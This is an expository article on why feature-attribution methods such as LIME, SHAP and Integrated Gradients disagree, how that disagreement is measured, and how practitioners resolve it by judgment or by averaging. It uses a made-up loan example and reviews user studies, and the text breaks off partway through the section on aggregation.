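# Resolving conflicting feature attributions by judgment, aggregation and consensus training

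## What feature attributions are and how conflict between them is measured

A feature is one input to a model, such as a person's income or one word of a sentence. A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for how much each contributed to a single prediction and in which direction. Procedures that produce these lists are called attribution methods, and they belong to the field of explainable machine learning. People in medicine, finance, law and science use these methods on models too complex to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. There are many attribution methods, and they often give conflicting scores for the same prediction of the same model.

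Take a bank whose model reads four facts about a loan applicant (income, debt, age of the account, number of late payments) and returns an approval score. The bank lends above a cut-off, and this applicant falls short of it. A positive attribution score means that the feature pushed the model's output up, towards approval, and a negative one that it pushed the output down. Here are three made-up attributions for this one decision, from three methods:

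| | Income | Debt | Account age | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| M2 | 0.20 | −0.45 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| M3 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

According to M1, the applicant should pay off debt and need not worry about late payments, but according to M3, late payments hurt the application most and the applicant's income also counted against it. A bank officer checking whether the model treats income sensibly would be satisfied with M1 and alarmed by M3.

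### Six attribution methods and the baseline

Two of the most widely used methods treat the model as a black box and only look at how its output responds to altered inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which generates many altered copies of the input, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The coefficients of the linear fit are the scores. KernelSHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and estimates Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint payoff among players that they took over from game theory:

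$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula takes every possible order of revealing the features one at a time and averages how much the expected prediction changes when feature $i$ is revealed. KernelSHAP gets these values from a weighted linear regression, so it closely resembles LIME, but LIME's weights decrease with distance from the input, whereas KernelSHAP's follow from the Shapley formula (with four features, a subset of one or three features weighs twice as much as a subset of two).

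The other four methods need access to the model's gradient. The plain gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output $f$ changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. Gradient×Input multiplies that rate by the feature's value. SmoothGrad, from *SmoothGrad* (2017), averages the plain gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_j),\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

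Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, collects gradients along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For a differentiable model these scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a rule that usually goes by the name of completeness.

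The reference input $x'$, or baseline, supplies the values that stand for absent features. Someone has to choose these values because most models cannot accept missing inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: all zeros, the population mean, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. The choice changes what a score means. The income score compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing if the baseline is zero, and with an average earner if it is the mean. KernelSHAP also requires a choice between replacement values that ignore the features present and values that are consistent with them. The two options give the same Shapley values in general only if the features are independent.

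These definitions can give very different scores, even for a model that anyone can read. Suppose the bank's model were linear and each extra thousand in income added 0.01 to the score. The applicant earns 40 thousand, the average applicant earns 38 thousand, and the standard deviation is 10 thousand. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give income 0.01. Gradient×Input gives 0.40, as does Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients from the average gives 0.02, which is also the SHAP value if the features are independent. LIME, with coefficients per standard deviation, gives about 0.10. Each number is correct under its own definition. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, separate scores that describe a rate of change (the plain gradient) from scores that describe a total change (Gradient×Input). They recommend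 comparing scores only with others of the same kind, but comparisons of attribution methods often mix the two.

### Six agreement metrics

An agreement metric measures how closely two attributions of the same prediction match. The standard set of six comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) and is based on interviews with data scientists about what they count as a conflict. These metrics compare only the order and sign of the scores, not the scores themselves. A raw difference between scores can mean little when the methods use different units. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), for example, SHAP values are in units of probability and LIME coefficients are in units per standard deviation.

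Four of the metrics look only at the top $k$ features, meaning the $k$ features with the largest scores in magnitude, whatever their sign:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that the two attributions have in common.
- Rank agreement is the share that both have in common and in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that both have in common and with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same feature, position and sign all at once.

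The remaining two apply to any set of features that the user cares about, up to all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which for $n$ features without ties is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order.

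Ranked by magnitude, the features in M1 are income, debt, account age and late payments. In M2 the order is debt, late payments, income and account age. The top-2 sets share only debt, so feature agreement is 1/2. Debt is second in M1 and first in M2, so rank agreement is 0. The rank differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, their squares sum to 10, and $r_s = 1 - 60/60 = 0$. Three of the six pairs of features have the same order in both. The order in M3 is account age, late payments, debt and income, which is nearly the reverse of M1.

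| | M1 and M2 | M1 and M3 | M2 and M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

M2 and M3 match best on rank agreement, since both have late payments in second place, while M1 and M2 match best on rank correlation. So a claim that two methods "agree" is incomplete without the metric used.

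Measuring conflict also requires knowing how much agreement chance would produce. Two random orderings of four features share, on average, half of their top 2 and put half of all pairs in the same order, and their average rank correlation is 0. On these three metrics, M1 and M2 agree exactly as much as two random orderings do on average.

M1 and M2 agree more closely when the features are sorted by signed score, from the strongest push towards approval to the strongest push against it. Both lists are then income, account age, late payments, debt, so the rank correlation is 1. Krishna and colleagues specify magnitude for the top-$k$ sets, and ranking by magnitude is the usual convention, but it discards the signs needed to see this agreement.

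### Faithfulness, infidelity and sensitivity

Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does with its inputs, whereas agreement compares one attribution with another. Faithfulness is hard to test directly because the true scores are rarely available. A complex model does not contain a list of contributions, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. Even full knowledge of the model would not settle the true scores, as the linear example shows, because the "true" score for income depends on whether one wants a rate, a total, or a comparison with the average. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct "usually ill-posed". Some fields have outside knowledge to compare with, such as the known location of a tumour in a scan, but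 that tests whether the attribution matches the world rather than the model. If a model relies on the wrong part of the scan, a faithful attribution will point to that part.

What researchers can do is alter the input and watch the output. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity this way:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb E_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the input, for example one that resets some features to the baseline. The attribution predicts that the output will change by $I^{\top}\Phi$, and the observed change is $f(x)-f(x-I)$. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

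In the loan example, each feature can be coded as 1 at the applicant's own value and 0 at the baseline, so the predicted change from resetting a feature is its score. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that resetting lowers the model's output by 0.30 for income and 0.10 for account age, and raises it by 0.40 for debt and 0.20 for late payments. If the four resets are equally likely, infidelity is 0.006 for M2, 0.019 for M1 and 0.075 for M3.

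Faithfulness correlation replaces the squared gap with a correlation. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, take subsets $S$ of the features, all of one size, reset each subset to its baseline values $\bar x_S$, and compute

$$\mu_F=\underset{S}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\Phi_i,\;f(x)-f(x_{[x_S=\bar x_S]})\Big)$$

With subsets of size one and the same four resets, M1 scores 0.98, M2 more than 0.99 and M3 0.48, where higher is better. So M1 and M2 both track this model closely, even though their rank correlation was zero. Two attributions can therefore conflict on a magnitude-based metric without either being badly wrong.

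The two faithfulness measures can also disagree. Doubling every score in M2 leaves its correlation unchanged, since correlation ignores scale, but raises its infidelity from 0.006 to 0.105, which is worse than M3's. Infidelity also depends on which alterations are used. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is the best possible attribution in the limit of tiny changes to single features, and that Shapley values are the best under one particular distribution of resets (after multiplying by the input). The choice of test therefore gives some methods an advantage, and researchers dispute which measure to trust.

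Sensitivity is how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, and lower is better. The common versions take the largest or the average change over small perturbations $\varepsilon$, as Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, write them:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{MAX}}=\max_{\|\varepsilon\|\le\delta}\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\varepsilon)\|,\qquad \mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{AVG}}=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\varepsilon)\|$$

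If a slightly higher income turned M1's scores into (0.46, −0.33, 0.15, −0.05), the change would have length 0.05. Testing every perturbation is impossible, so in practice the maximum is taken over a random sample. An applicant would reasonably distrust scores that swing with each small change. But as Yeh and colleagues point out, a method that returned the same scores for every input would have a sensitivity of zero and explain nothing.

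### How often methods conflict in practice

Krishna and colleagues applied their six metrics to all six methods above, using tables, news sentences and photographs. The tables were COMPAS, with 7 features on 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features on 1,000 loan applicants. For these they trained logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, on the AG News collection, and used ResNet-18, a ready-made image classifier, for the photographs. They ran the methods that rely on random sampling either to convergence or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise should account for little of what they found.

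On COMPAS with the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was bound to look better, because any two top-5 lists drawn from 7 features share at least 3, and random lists share 71% on average. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on every metric, as did Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, but every pairing across those two groups disagreed strongly. This pattern is expected from the linear example, and it suggests that much of the measured conflict on tabular data comes from comparing rates with totals. German Credit, which has more features, showed more conflict than COMPAS.

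The AG News comparison used the top 11 words, a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was low, under 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Chance alone would give roughly 0.02 for sentences of about 44 words, so the methods were probably not ranking words at random. Feature agreement reached 0.61 between plain gradient and Gradient×Input.

Rank correlations between methods varied most on the photographs. The correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units matters. This is plausible, but the two pairs also use different methods, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of unit size from the effect of method.

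Those measurements date from 2022 and used models that are small by current standards, but the problem persists in newer models. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, on three models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA from its sequence. Mean rank correlation between pairs of methods ranged from −0.021 to 0.373. The highest was between LIME and in-silico mutagenesis, a method that changes the sequence and records the effect on the prediction.

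They also compared the 20 top positions using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. The highest mean among the ten pairs of methods was 0.494, and Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions. That somewhat overstates the conflict, because two lists of 20 with a Jaccard index of 0.494 share about 13 positions, or a feature agreement of roughly 0.66, though the other nine pairs agreed less.

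There is less evidence on other kinds of data. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) ran five methods on a language model of about 400 million parameters. They found a mean Jaccard index of 0.27 over the top 20 word pieces, equivalent to two methods sharing 8 or 9 of their top 20. The comparison covers only five abstracts, one per disease category, which is too few for a reliable estimate. For images, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study on blood smears, reports a rank correlation of 0.48 between LIME and SHAP, far below the 0.90 that Krishna and colleagues found for LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs. The rate at which attribution methods conflict, even for the same two methods, seems to vary with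 the model, the data, the units and the metric.

When attribution methods conflict, someone still has to decide what to tell the loan applicant. Practitioners can choose one attribution by judgment, or merge several into an aggregate explanation, which is a single attribution or ranking computed from the outputs of several methods. They can also use consensus training, which adds a term to the model's training objective that rewards agreement between methods, or report nothing until the cause of the conflict is clear. Merging and consensus training both produce agreement. This is not hard to do, because a single merged list has nothing to conflict with. It is much less clear whether this agreement makes the attribution more faithful to the model or only hides the uncertainty that the conflict revealed.

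## How data scientists choose between conflicting explanations

Letting practitioners decide between conflicting attributions requires no extra computation. Krishna and colleagues studied how people make this choice by interviewing data scientists about the conflicts they meet at work and by running an online study in which participants said which of two conflicting attributions they would rely on. The final figures appeared in the 2024 journal version of their paper.

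### What data scientists count as a conflict

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies for half an hour each. All 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often encountered some form of conflict between explanations. They were recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, where one would expect to find people who run several methods at once. The interviews therefore show that conflict is routine for specialists, but not how often other data scientists, who may run only SHAP, notice it.

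The interviewees named four differences that they treat as a conflict, and these became the basis of the six agreement metrics:

| Difference between two attributions | Interviewees who named it | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 21 of 25 (84%) | Feature agreement |
| Sign of the top features | 19 of 25 (76%) | Sign agreement |
| Order of the top features | 18 of 25 (72%) | Rank agreement |
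| Relative order of features the user cares about | 16 of 25 (64%) | Rank correlation, pairwise rank agreement |

Interviewees usually look at the top 5 to 10 features. One interviewee described two attributions for the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and another in which it counted against it. The interviewee concluded that the prediction could be trusted under the first attribution but not the second, so the choice between them also determined whether the model seemed sound.

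Almost everyone (24 of 25) said that raw scores are not comparable across methods, and they compare order and sign instead. This is sensible, but some conflicts over order still come from differences in units. In the linear loan model, the plain gradient for income is 0.01 per thousand. If the bank recorded income in single units of currency, the gradient would be 0.00001 and income would fall in the plain gradient's ranking, even though every prediction would stay the same. The Gradient×Input score would not change.

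### Which attribution they rely on

The online study also had 25 participants. Thirteen were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and 12 were data scientists and engineers from companies. Krishna and colleagues introduce them as "another set of 25 data scientists", but 12 of them had already taken part in the interviews. These were presumably the 12 from industry, since the interviews included only people who worked at companies. The two studies share too many participants for one to confirm the other.

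Each participant saw five pairs of attributions, drawn from the 15 possible pairings of the six methods. Both attributions in a pair explained the same prediction by a neural network trained on COMPAS and appeared side by side as bar charts of all seven features. Participants also received short descriptions of the features and methods, with links to the methods' papers, and were told to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk. They first rated how much the two attributions agreed, on a four-point scale. Those who saw any conflict were then asked "which explanation would you rely on?" They chose one of the two or "it depends", and explained their choice in writing.

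In 68% of the ratings, participants said that the two attributions mostly or completely disagreed. How severe these conflicts were is unclear. Krishna and colleagues write in the main text that they picked examples with high disagreement, but according to their appendix they picked the defendant with the *highest* rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would be the pair's mildest conflict. Severe conflicts were available, since 14 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, according to the journal version (revised from 10).

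Participants answered "it depends" in 38% of conflicts. When they chose a method, they strongly favoured KernelSHAP, which they picked 66.7% of the time, against 7.0% for Gradient×Input. These percentages must refer to conflicts in which the method was one of the two on offer, because 66.7% and 38% add up to more than 100%. They would fit 28 choices out of 42 and 3 out of 43, which are small samples from even fewer people, because each participant answered five prompts. Academics picked SHAP in 60% of conflicts and industry participants in 80%.

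Krishna and colleagues sorted the written reasons into three themes:

| Reason for the choice | All | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method's theory or publication date | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Fit with intuition | 32% | 40% | 26% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% | 7.5% | 26% |

At least one of these percentages must be wrong, because an overall 23% for tabular data would require about five industry answers for every academic one, while an overall 33% for theory would require roughly equal numbers. The comparison between academia and industry is therefore only approximate.

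Data scientists' preference for KernelSHAP had little to do with the particular attributions they saw. The most common reasons for choosing it were that SHAP is better for tabular data (36%) and that they were familiar with it (25%). Only 14% of the reasons were that it is a better algorithm overall. For Integrated Gradients, 86% of the reasons were that its paper was better. The study's information page may have encouraged this answer, because it described Integrated Gradients as a way to satisfy two axioms and SmoothGrad only as a weighted average of gradients.

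Participants also had little information on which to base a choice. They saw two bar charts and a line or two about each method, and could not query the model, look at other defendants, or change an input to see how the output changed. That left reputation and intuition as almost the only grounds for choosing. One participant who answered "it depends" asked to see the model's final prediction and the feature values. A data scientist with a live model and a real applicant could investigate further, or might be in too much of a hurry. The study cannot show which they would do at work, because it records only what people said they would rely on when their answer had no consequences.

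### Twelve people behind the 86%

The online study's main result is that 86% of practitioners resolve conflicts with ad hoc heuristics or do not know how to resolve them. This figure comes from a questionnaire that participants answered after the five prompts. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used attribution methods in their work, and 19 of these answered the questions about conflict. Fourteen said they encounter conflicts. Three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue.

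The 14 people then described how they resolve conflicts in their daily work. Seven (50%) relied on personal preference or rules of thumb. Five (36%) had no clear way of resolving conflicts, and some of these hoped that researchers would provide one. The other two (14%) proposed measuring faithfulness. The 86% figure combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14 people.

Krishna and colleagues twice present the 86% figure as a share of the online study's participants, but it is 12 out of 14, and 12 out of all 25 participants would be 48%. The 14 were not a random sample of practitioners who encounter conflicting explanations. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 60% to 96%.

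The label "ad hoc" also covers very different habits. It includes choosing a method because it is recent or has a well-documented software package, but also because of its theoretical results or rules of thumb from published research. The appendix puts all of these under the heading "arbitrary decisions", but choosing a method because someone has proved something relevant about it is not arbitrary. If only three of the seven belonged in a better category, the 86% would fall to 64%.

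Others can easily omit such details when they cite the result. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, a paper on predicting where hospital patients should go after discharge, describes the work as a survey of "real world data scientists" that found no consistent or principled way of handling conflicts. But more than half of the online participants were academics, and two of the 14 did name a principled way. The answers support a more limited claim, that hardly anyone in a small group of fairly specialised users had a systematic procedure.

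### The case for judgment

Data scientists can still choose well without a systematic procedure, because the person who asks for an explanation knows what it is for, and different purposes call for different attributions. One participant answered "it depends", writing that the choice depended on whether one wants to compare a case with some baseline or to understand "the immediate local behavior". The first purpose calls for a total change and the second for a rate of change. No calculation on the two attributions alone can show which of these the user needs.

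Some of the participants' rules of thumb also reflect real properties of the methods. One participant saw no reason to believe that the gradient holds "anywhere other than very locally", which is correct for any nonlinear model. The preference for LIME and SHAP on tabular data also has some basis. Many tabular models are ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and Krishna and colleagues could run only LIME and KernelSHAP on theirs. The online study used a neural network, which does have a gradient, but sex and type of charge are categories, and a gradient measures the effect of changing them slightly, which is impossible for a real defendant. Publication date is a much worse guide, because a newer method may measure something different.

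People can also weigh the cost of a mistake. Suppose the bank officer thinks there is only a 10% chance that M3 is right and the model counts income against the applicant. If missing such a fault would cost the bank 50 times as much as checking for it, the expected loss from ignoring M3 is five times the cost of the check. The officer should therefore check, even though M3 is probably wrong. An automatic rule that kept only the most faithful of the three attributions would discard the warning.

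Using a faithfulness metric still requires judgment, since someone has to choose the metric. Krishna and colleagues recommend defining the goal of the explanation first and then selecting the method that best meets it. A person still makes the decision, but does so before seeing the results.

That timing matters because choosing before looking at the attributions limits wishful selection. Participants who chose by theory, date or data type mostly did so without referring to the attributions in front of them. A data scientist who always uses SHAP out of habit, for example, cannot pick whichever attribution looks best for each applicant, so the scores for different applicants at least remain comparable. Habit is still a poor reason to think that SHAP is faithful. Data scientists who choose by intuition look at the attributions first, so they can pick the ones they hoped to see.

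### What happens when people choose by intuition

In the online study, about a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing an attribution were that it matched their intuition better. Such intuitions are usually about the world, whereas a faithful attribution describes the model. One participant preferred an attribution because it gave positive scores to features that seem relevant to predicting reoffending, such as the number of prior crimes. But Krishna and colleagues had trained the network to reproduce the COMPAS risk score, and a feature can matter a lot for reoffending but have little effect on that network's output. Another participant chose KernelSHAP because it matched "my guess, which is not necessary true".

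Choosing explanations by plausibility is most harmful when the model is flawed. One participant noted that Gradient×Input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. If the model does rely on race, a reader who rejects such an attribution as implausible discards evidence of the flaw that the explanation should have exposed.

Running more attribution methods can make a loan officer less likely to find a fault in a model if the officer keeps whichever attribution looks most sensible. Suppose a loan model wrongly counts income against applicants, and each method has a 70% chance of revealing this, independently of the others. An officer who runs one method and reports its result will find the fault 70% of the time. An officer who runs two and keeps the more sensible-looking attribution will find it only if both reveal it, which happens 49% of the time.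 With three methods, the figure is 34%.

The same habit also screens out false alarms. If each method has a 10% chance of showing the fault in a sound model, and their errors are independent, both will show it only 1% of the time. In practice the errors are probably correlated, so both effects would be weaker. Still, choosing by intuition is defensible when the model is very likely sound and most surprising explanations are caused by the method. It is a bad way to audit a model, because an audit is meant to establish whether the model is sound. An institution that would rather not find a fault has an even stronger incentive to choose explanations this way.

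All of this assumes that people notice when an attribution looks wrong, and there is evidence that they often do not. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave each data scientist one of two tools to examine a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One was SHAP, applied to an ensemble of decision trees. The other was a generalized additive model, a sum of separate curves, one per feature, that is simple enough to read directly.

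Kaur and colleagues first observed 11 people at a large technology company working with data in which the researchers had planted several problems. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so that predicted income jumped at exactly 38. Only 4 of the 11 noticed something odd. Participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six kinds of problem, yet they rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense". Others trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used, which resembles choosing KernelSHAP because it is familiar.

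Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people and showed about half of them manipulated explanations, in which the feature names were rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important and vice versa. These participants' confidence that the explanations were reasonable did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw the real ones, although it should have been lower if intuition were good at recognising a wrong explanation. They did have less confidence in the model, so they seem to have blamed it for a fault in the explanation. Their ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment did not differ significantly either, and over two thirds of all participants gave it a favourable rating.

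Few participants could say what the scores meant. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were somewhat more sceptical, although experience correlated only weakly with confidence in the explanations (−0.17).

Each participant in Kaur and colleagues' research used only one tool, so nobody had to choose between conflicting attributions. A conflict might make people more careful, because it shows that at least one attribution is incomplete. It might also let them dismiss the surprising attribution and keep the other. The research does not show which of these happens. It does weaken the case for judgment in one respect, because choosing well for a purpose requires knowing what the scores mean, and most of the survey participants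 did not.

### Choosing by task performance

Data scientists could also replace judgment with a test of which explanations are most useful. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) uses application-grounded evaluation in a user study of methods that include LIME and SHAP. In such an evaluation, people do a realistic task with the help of explanations, and researchers measure how well they do it. Nobody has to decide which attribution looks right, or even which is most faithful. If loan officers make better decisions with SHAP than with LIME, the bank has a practical reason to use SHAP.

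*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports an experiment in which analysts, who could decline or escalate a case, worked with either a model's output alone or the output plus an explanation. The explanation methods included TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, and TreeInterpreter, which follows a prediction through the splits of the trees. No method significantly improved any measure of decision quality compared with the model's output alone. Analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP (p = 0.01), with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03) and across all explanation groups combined (p = 0.03). The methods did not differ significantly from one another on any measure.

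So the test gave the analysts no reason to prefer one method to another, and some reason to use none of them. A larger experiment might still find that some methods are more useful than others. The explanations do seem to have influenced decisions, since analysts declined fewer cases with most of the methods than with the model's output alone, but this made no measurable difference to the outcomes.

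Even if one method clearly led to the best task performance, it might not help analysts with other kinds of cases, because performance also depends on the task, the people and the quality of the model. Better performance also doesn't show that an attribution is faithful to the model, since an attribution could improve decisions by drawing attention to facts about the case that the model ignores. That would be a good outcome for an analyst whose job is to get the decision right, but the loan applicant needs to know why the model rejected the application. If late payments caused the rejection, an attribution that leaves them out misinforms the applicant, even if it helps the officer decide.

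## Averaging the scores of several attribution methods

A bank that does not want to choose between its three attributions can average them. The idea comes from machine learning, where averaging several models' predictions is usually more accurate than using a typical single model, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, argue that the same should hold for attribution methods, since each has its own weaknesses. The plain gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, LIME replaces the model with a linear approximation, and Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline. If these flaws push the score for income in different directions, the average should be closer to the truth than a typical single score.

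Averaging may also make attributions harder to manipulate. Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can alter an input slightly to change the attribution without changing the prediction. Attacks tailored to one method often fail on others, and Rieger and Hansen report that averaged attributions were much more robust to attack than single ones. Decker and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no single method can be faithful to every model, so a user who always relies on one method will sometimes rely on the wrong one.

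The argument that averaging cancels errors depends on there being one true attribution, which Rieger and Hansen state as a hypothesis. The argument does not hold when the methods measure different things. In the linear loan model, averaging the plain gradient for income (0.01) with Gradient×Input (0.40) gives 0.205, which is neither a rate nor a total. Averaging makes most sense for methods that estimate the same quantity with different errors.

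### Putting the scores on one scale

Methods with the same aim can produce scores of very different sizes. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) gives three examples from image classification. RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes, gives scores between 0 and 1. PolyCAM, which combines the activations of a network's convolutional layers, can give any positive number. SmoothGrad usually gives tiny numbers around zero. PolyCAM would almost completely outweigh the other two in an average of the raw scores.

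They compare four ways of rescaling an attribution $\Phi$ before averaging:

$$\frac{\Phi-\min\Phi}{\max\Phi-\min\Phi},\qquad \frac{\Phi-\mu(\Phi)}{\sigma(\Phi)},\qquad \frac{\Phi}{\|\Phi\|_1},\qquad \frac{\Phi}{\|\Phi\|_2}$$

The first, linear scaling, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The second, z-scoring, gives them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other two divide the scores by the sum of their absolute values and by the length of the score vector, respectively. In the loan example, the absolute scores in each of M1, M2 and M3 already add up to 1, so these attributions are ready to average.

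Mahlau and Nolde judged the results with two tests. The insertion test starts from an image of random noise and restores the real pixels in order of importance. The deletion test replaces the real pixels with noise in the same order. If the order is good, the predicted probability rises quickly in the first test and falls quickly in the second. Linear scaling gave the best insertion score, and division by the sum or the length gave the best deletion scores. They chose z-scoring, which came close to the best score on both tests.

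Rescaling can also lose information. Linear scaling and z-scoring move the zero point, so a score of 0 no longer means that the feature had no effect. Decker and colleagues take absolute values and divide by the largest, which removes the signs. In the loan example, this gives averages of 0.56 for income, 0.70 for debt, 0.47 for account age and 0.51 for late payments. Income now ranks second, and a reader can't tell from the averages that M3 counted it against the applicant. Losing the signs may not matter much in a heatmap of a photograph, but a loan applicant needs to know whether each feature helped or hurt the application.

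### Means, medians and penalties for conflict

Rieger and Hansen's first scheme is the plain mean of the $k$ rescaled attributions:

$$\bar\Phi=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Phi^{(j)}$$

For the loan applicant, averaging gives income 0.20, debt −0.32, account age 0.20 and late payments −0.22. Income and account age have the same average, although the scores for income vary far more across methods, from −0.10 to 0.50.

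Their second scheme takes this conflict into account by dividing each feature's mean by the spread of its scores:

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{Var}}_i=\frac{\bar\Phi_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s scores across the methods, and the constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. The standard deviation is 0.24 for income and 0.15 for account age. With $\epsilon=0$, account age scores 1.36, clearly ahead of income at 0.82.

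How much this matters depends on $\epsilon$, which Rieger and Hansen set to ten times the average standard deviation in the dataset. If we treat the four loan features as the dataset, $\epsilon$ is about 1.5, and account age leads income by only 6% instead of 66%. At that setting, the second scheme is little more than the plain mean.

Bhatt and colleagues arrive at the mean by a different route. They define the aggregate explanation as a centroid, the attribution with the smallest total distance to the ones being combined:

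$$\Phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\Phi}\sum_{j=1}^{k}D\big(\Phi,\Phi^{(j)}\big)^p$$

The centroid is the mean under squared Euclidean distance, and the median of each feature's scores under the sum of absolute differences. In the example, the medians are 0.20 for income, −0.30 for debt, 0.15 for account age and −0.30 for late payments. A single extreme score affects the median less than the mean. If M3's score for income were −1.00, the mean would fall to −0.10 while the median would stay at 0.20. Using the centroid of rankings instead of scores leads to voting rules.

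Averaging also tends to spread importance over more features. Bhatt and colleagues measure the complexity of an attribution by the entropy of the features' shares of the total absolute score, which is lowest when one feature has the whole total and highest when all features have equal shares. The entropies of M1, M2 and M3 are 1.14, 1.19 and 1.28. The entropy of their mean is 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four features, so the officer would get a less selective explanation than any of the three. Bhatt and colleagues propose two search procedures for finding simpler combinations, which are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. On one image of a handwritten 4, the better procedure found a combination with an entropy of 3.21, compared with 3.69 for the simplest single method.

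Mahlau and Nolde penalise conflict by subtraction. They borrow from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for choosing the next experiment that balances the expected result against its uncertainty. One of its standard rules adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

$$\Phi^{\mathrm{UCB}}_i=\bar\Phi_i+\varepsilon\,\sigma_i$$

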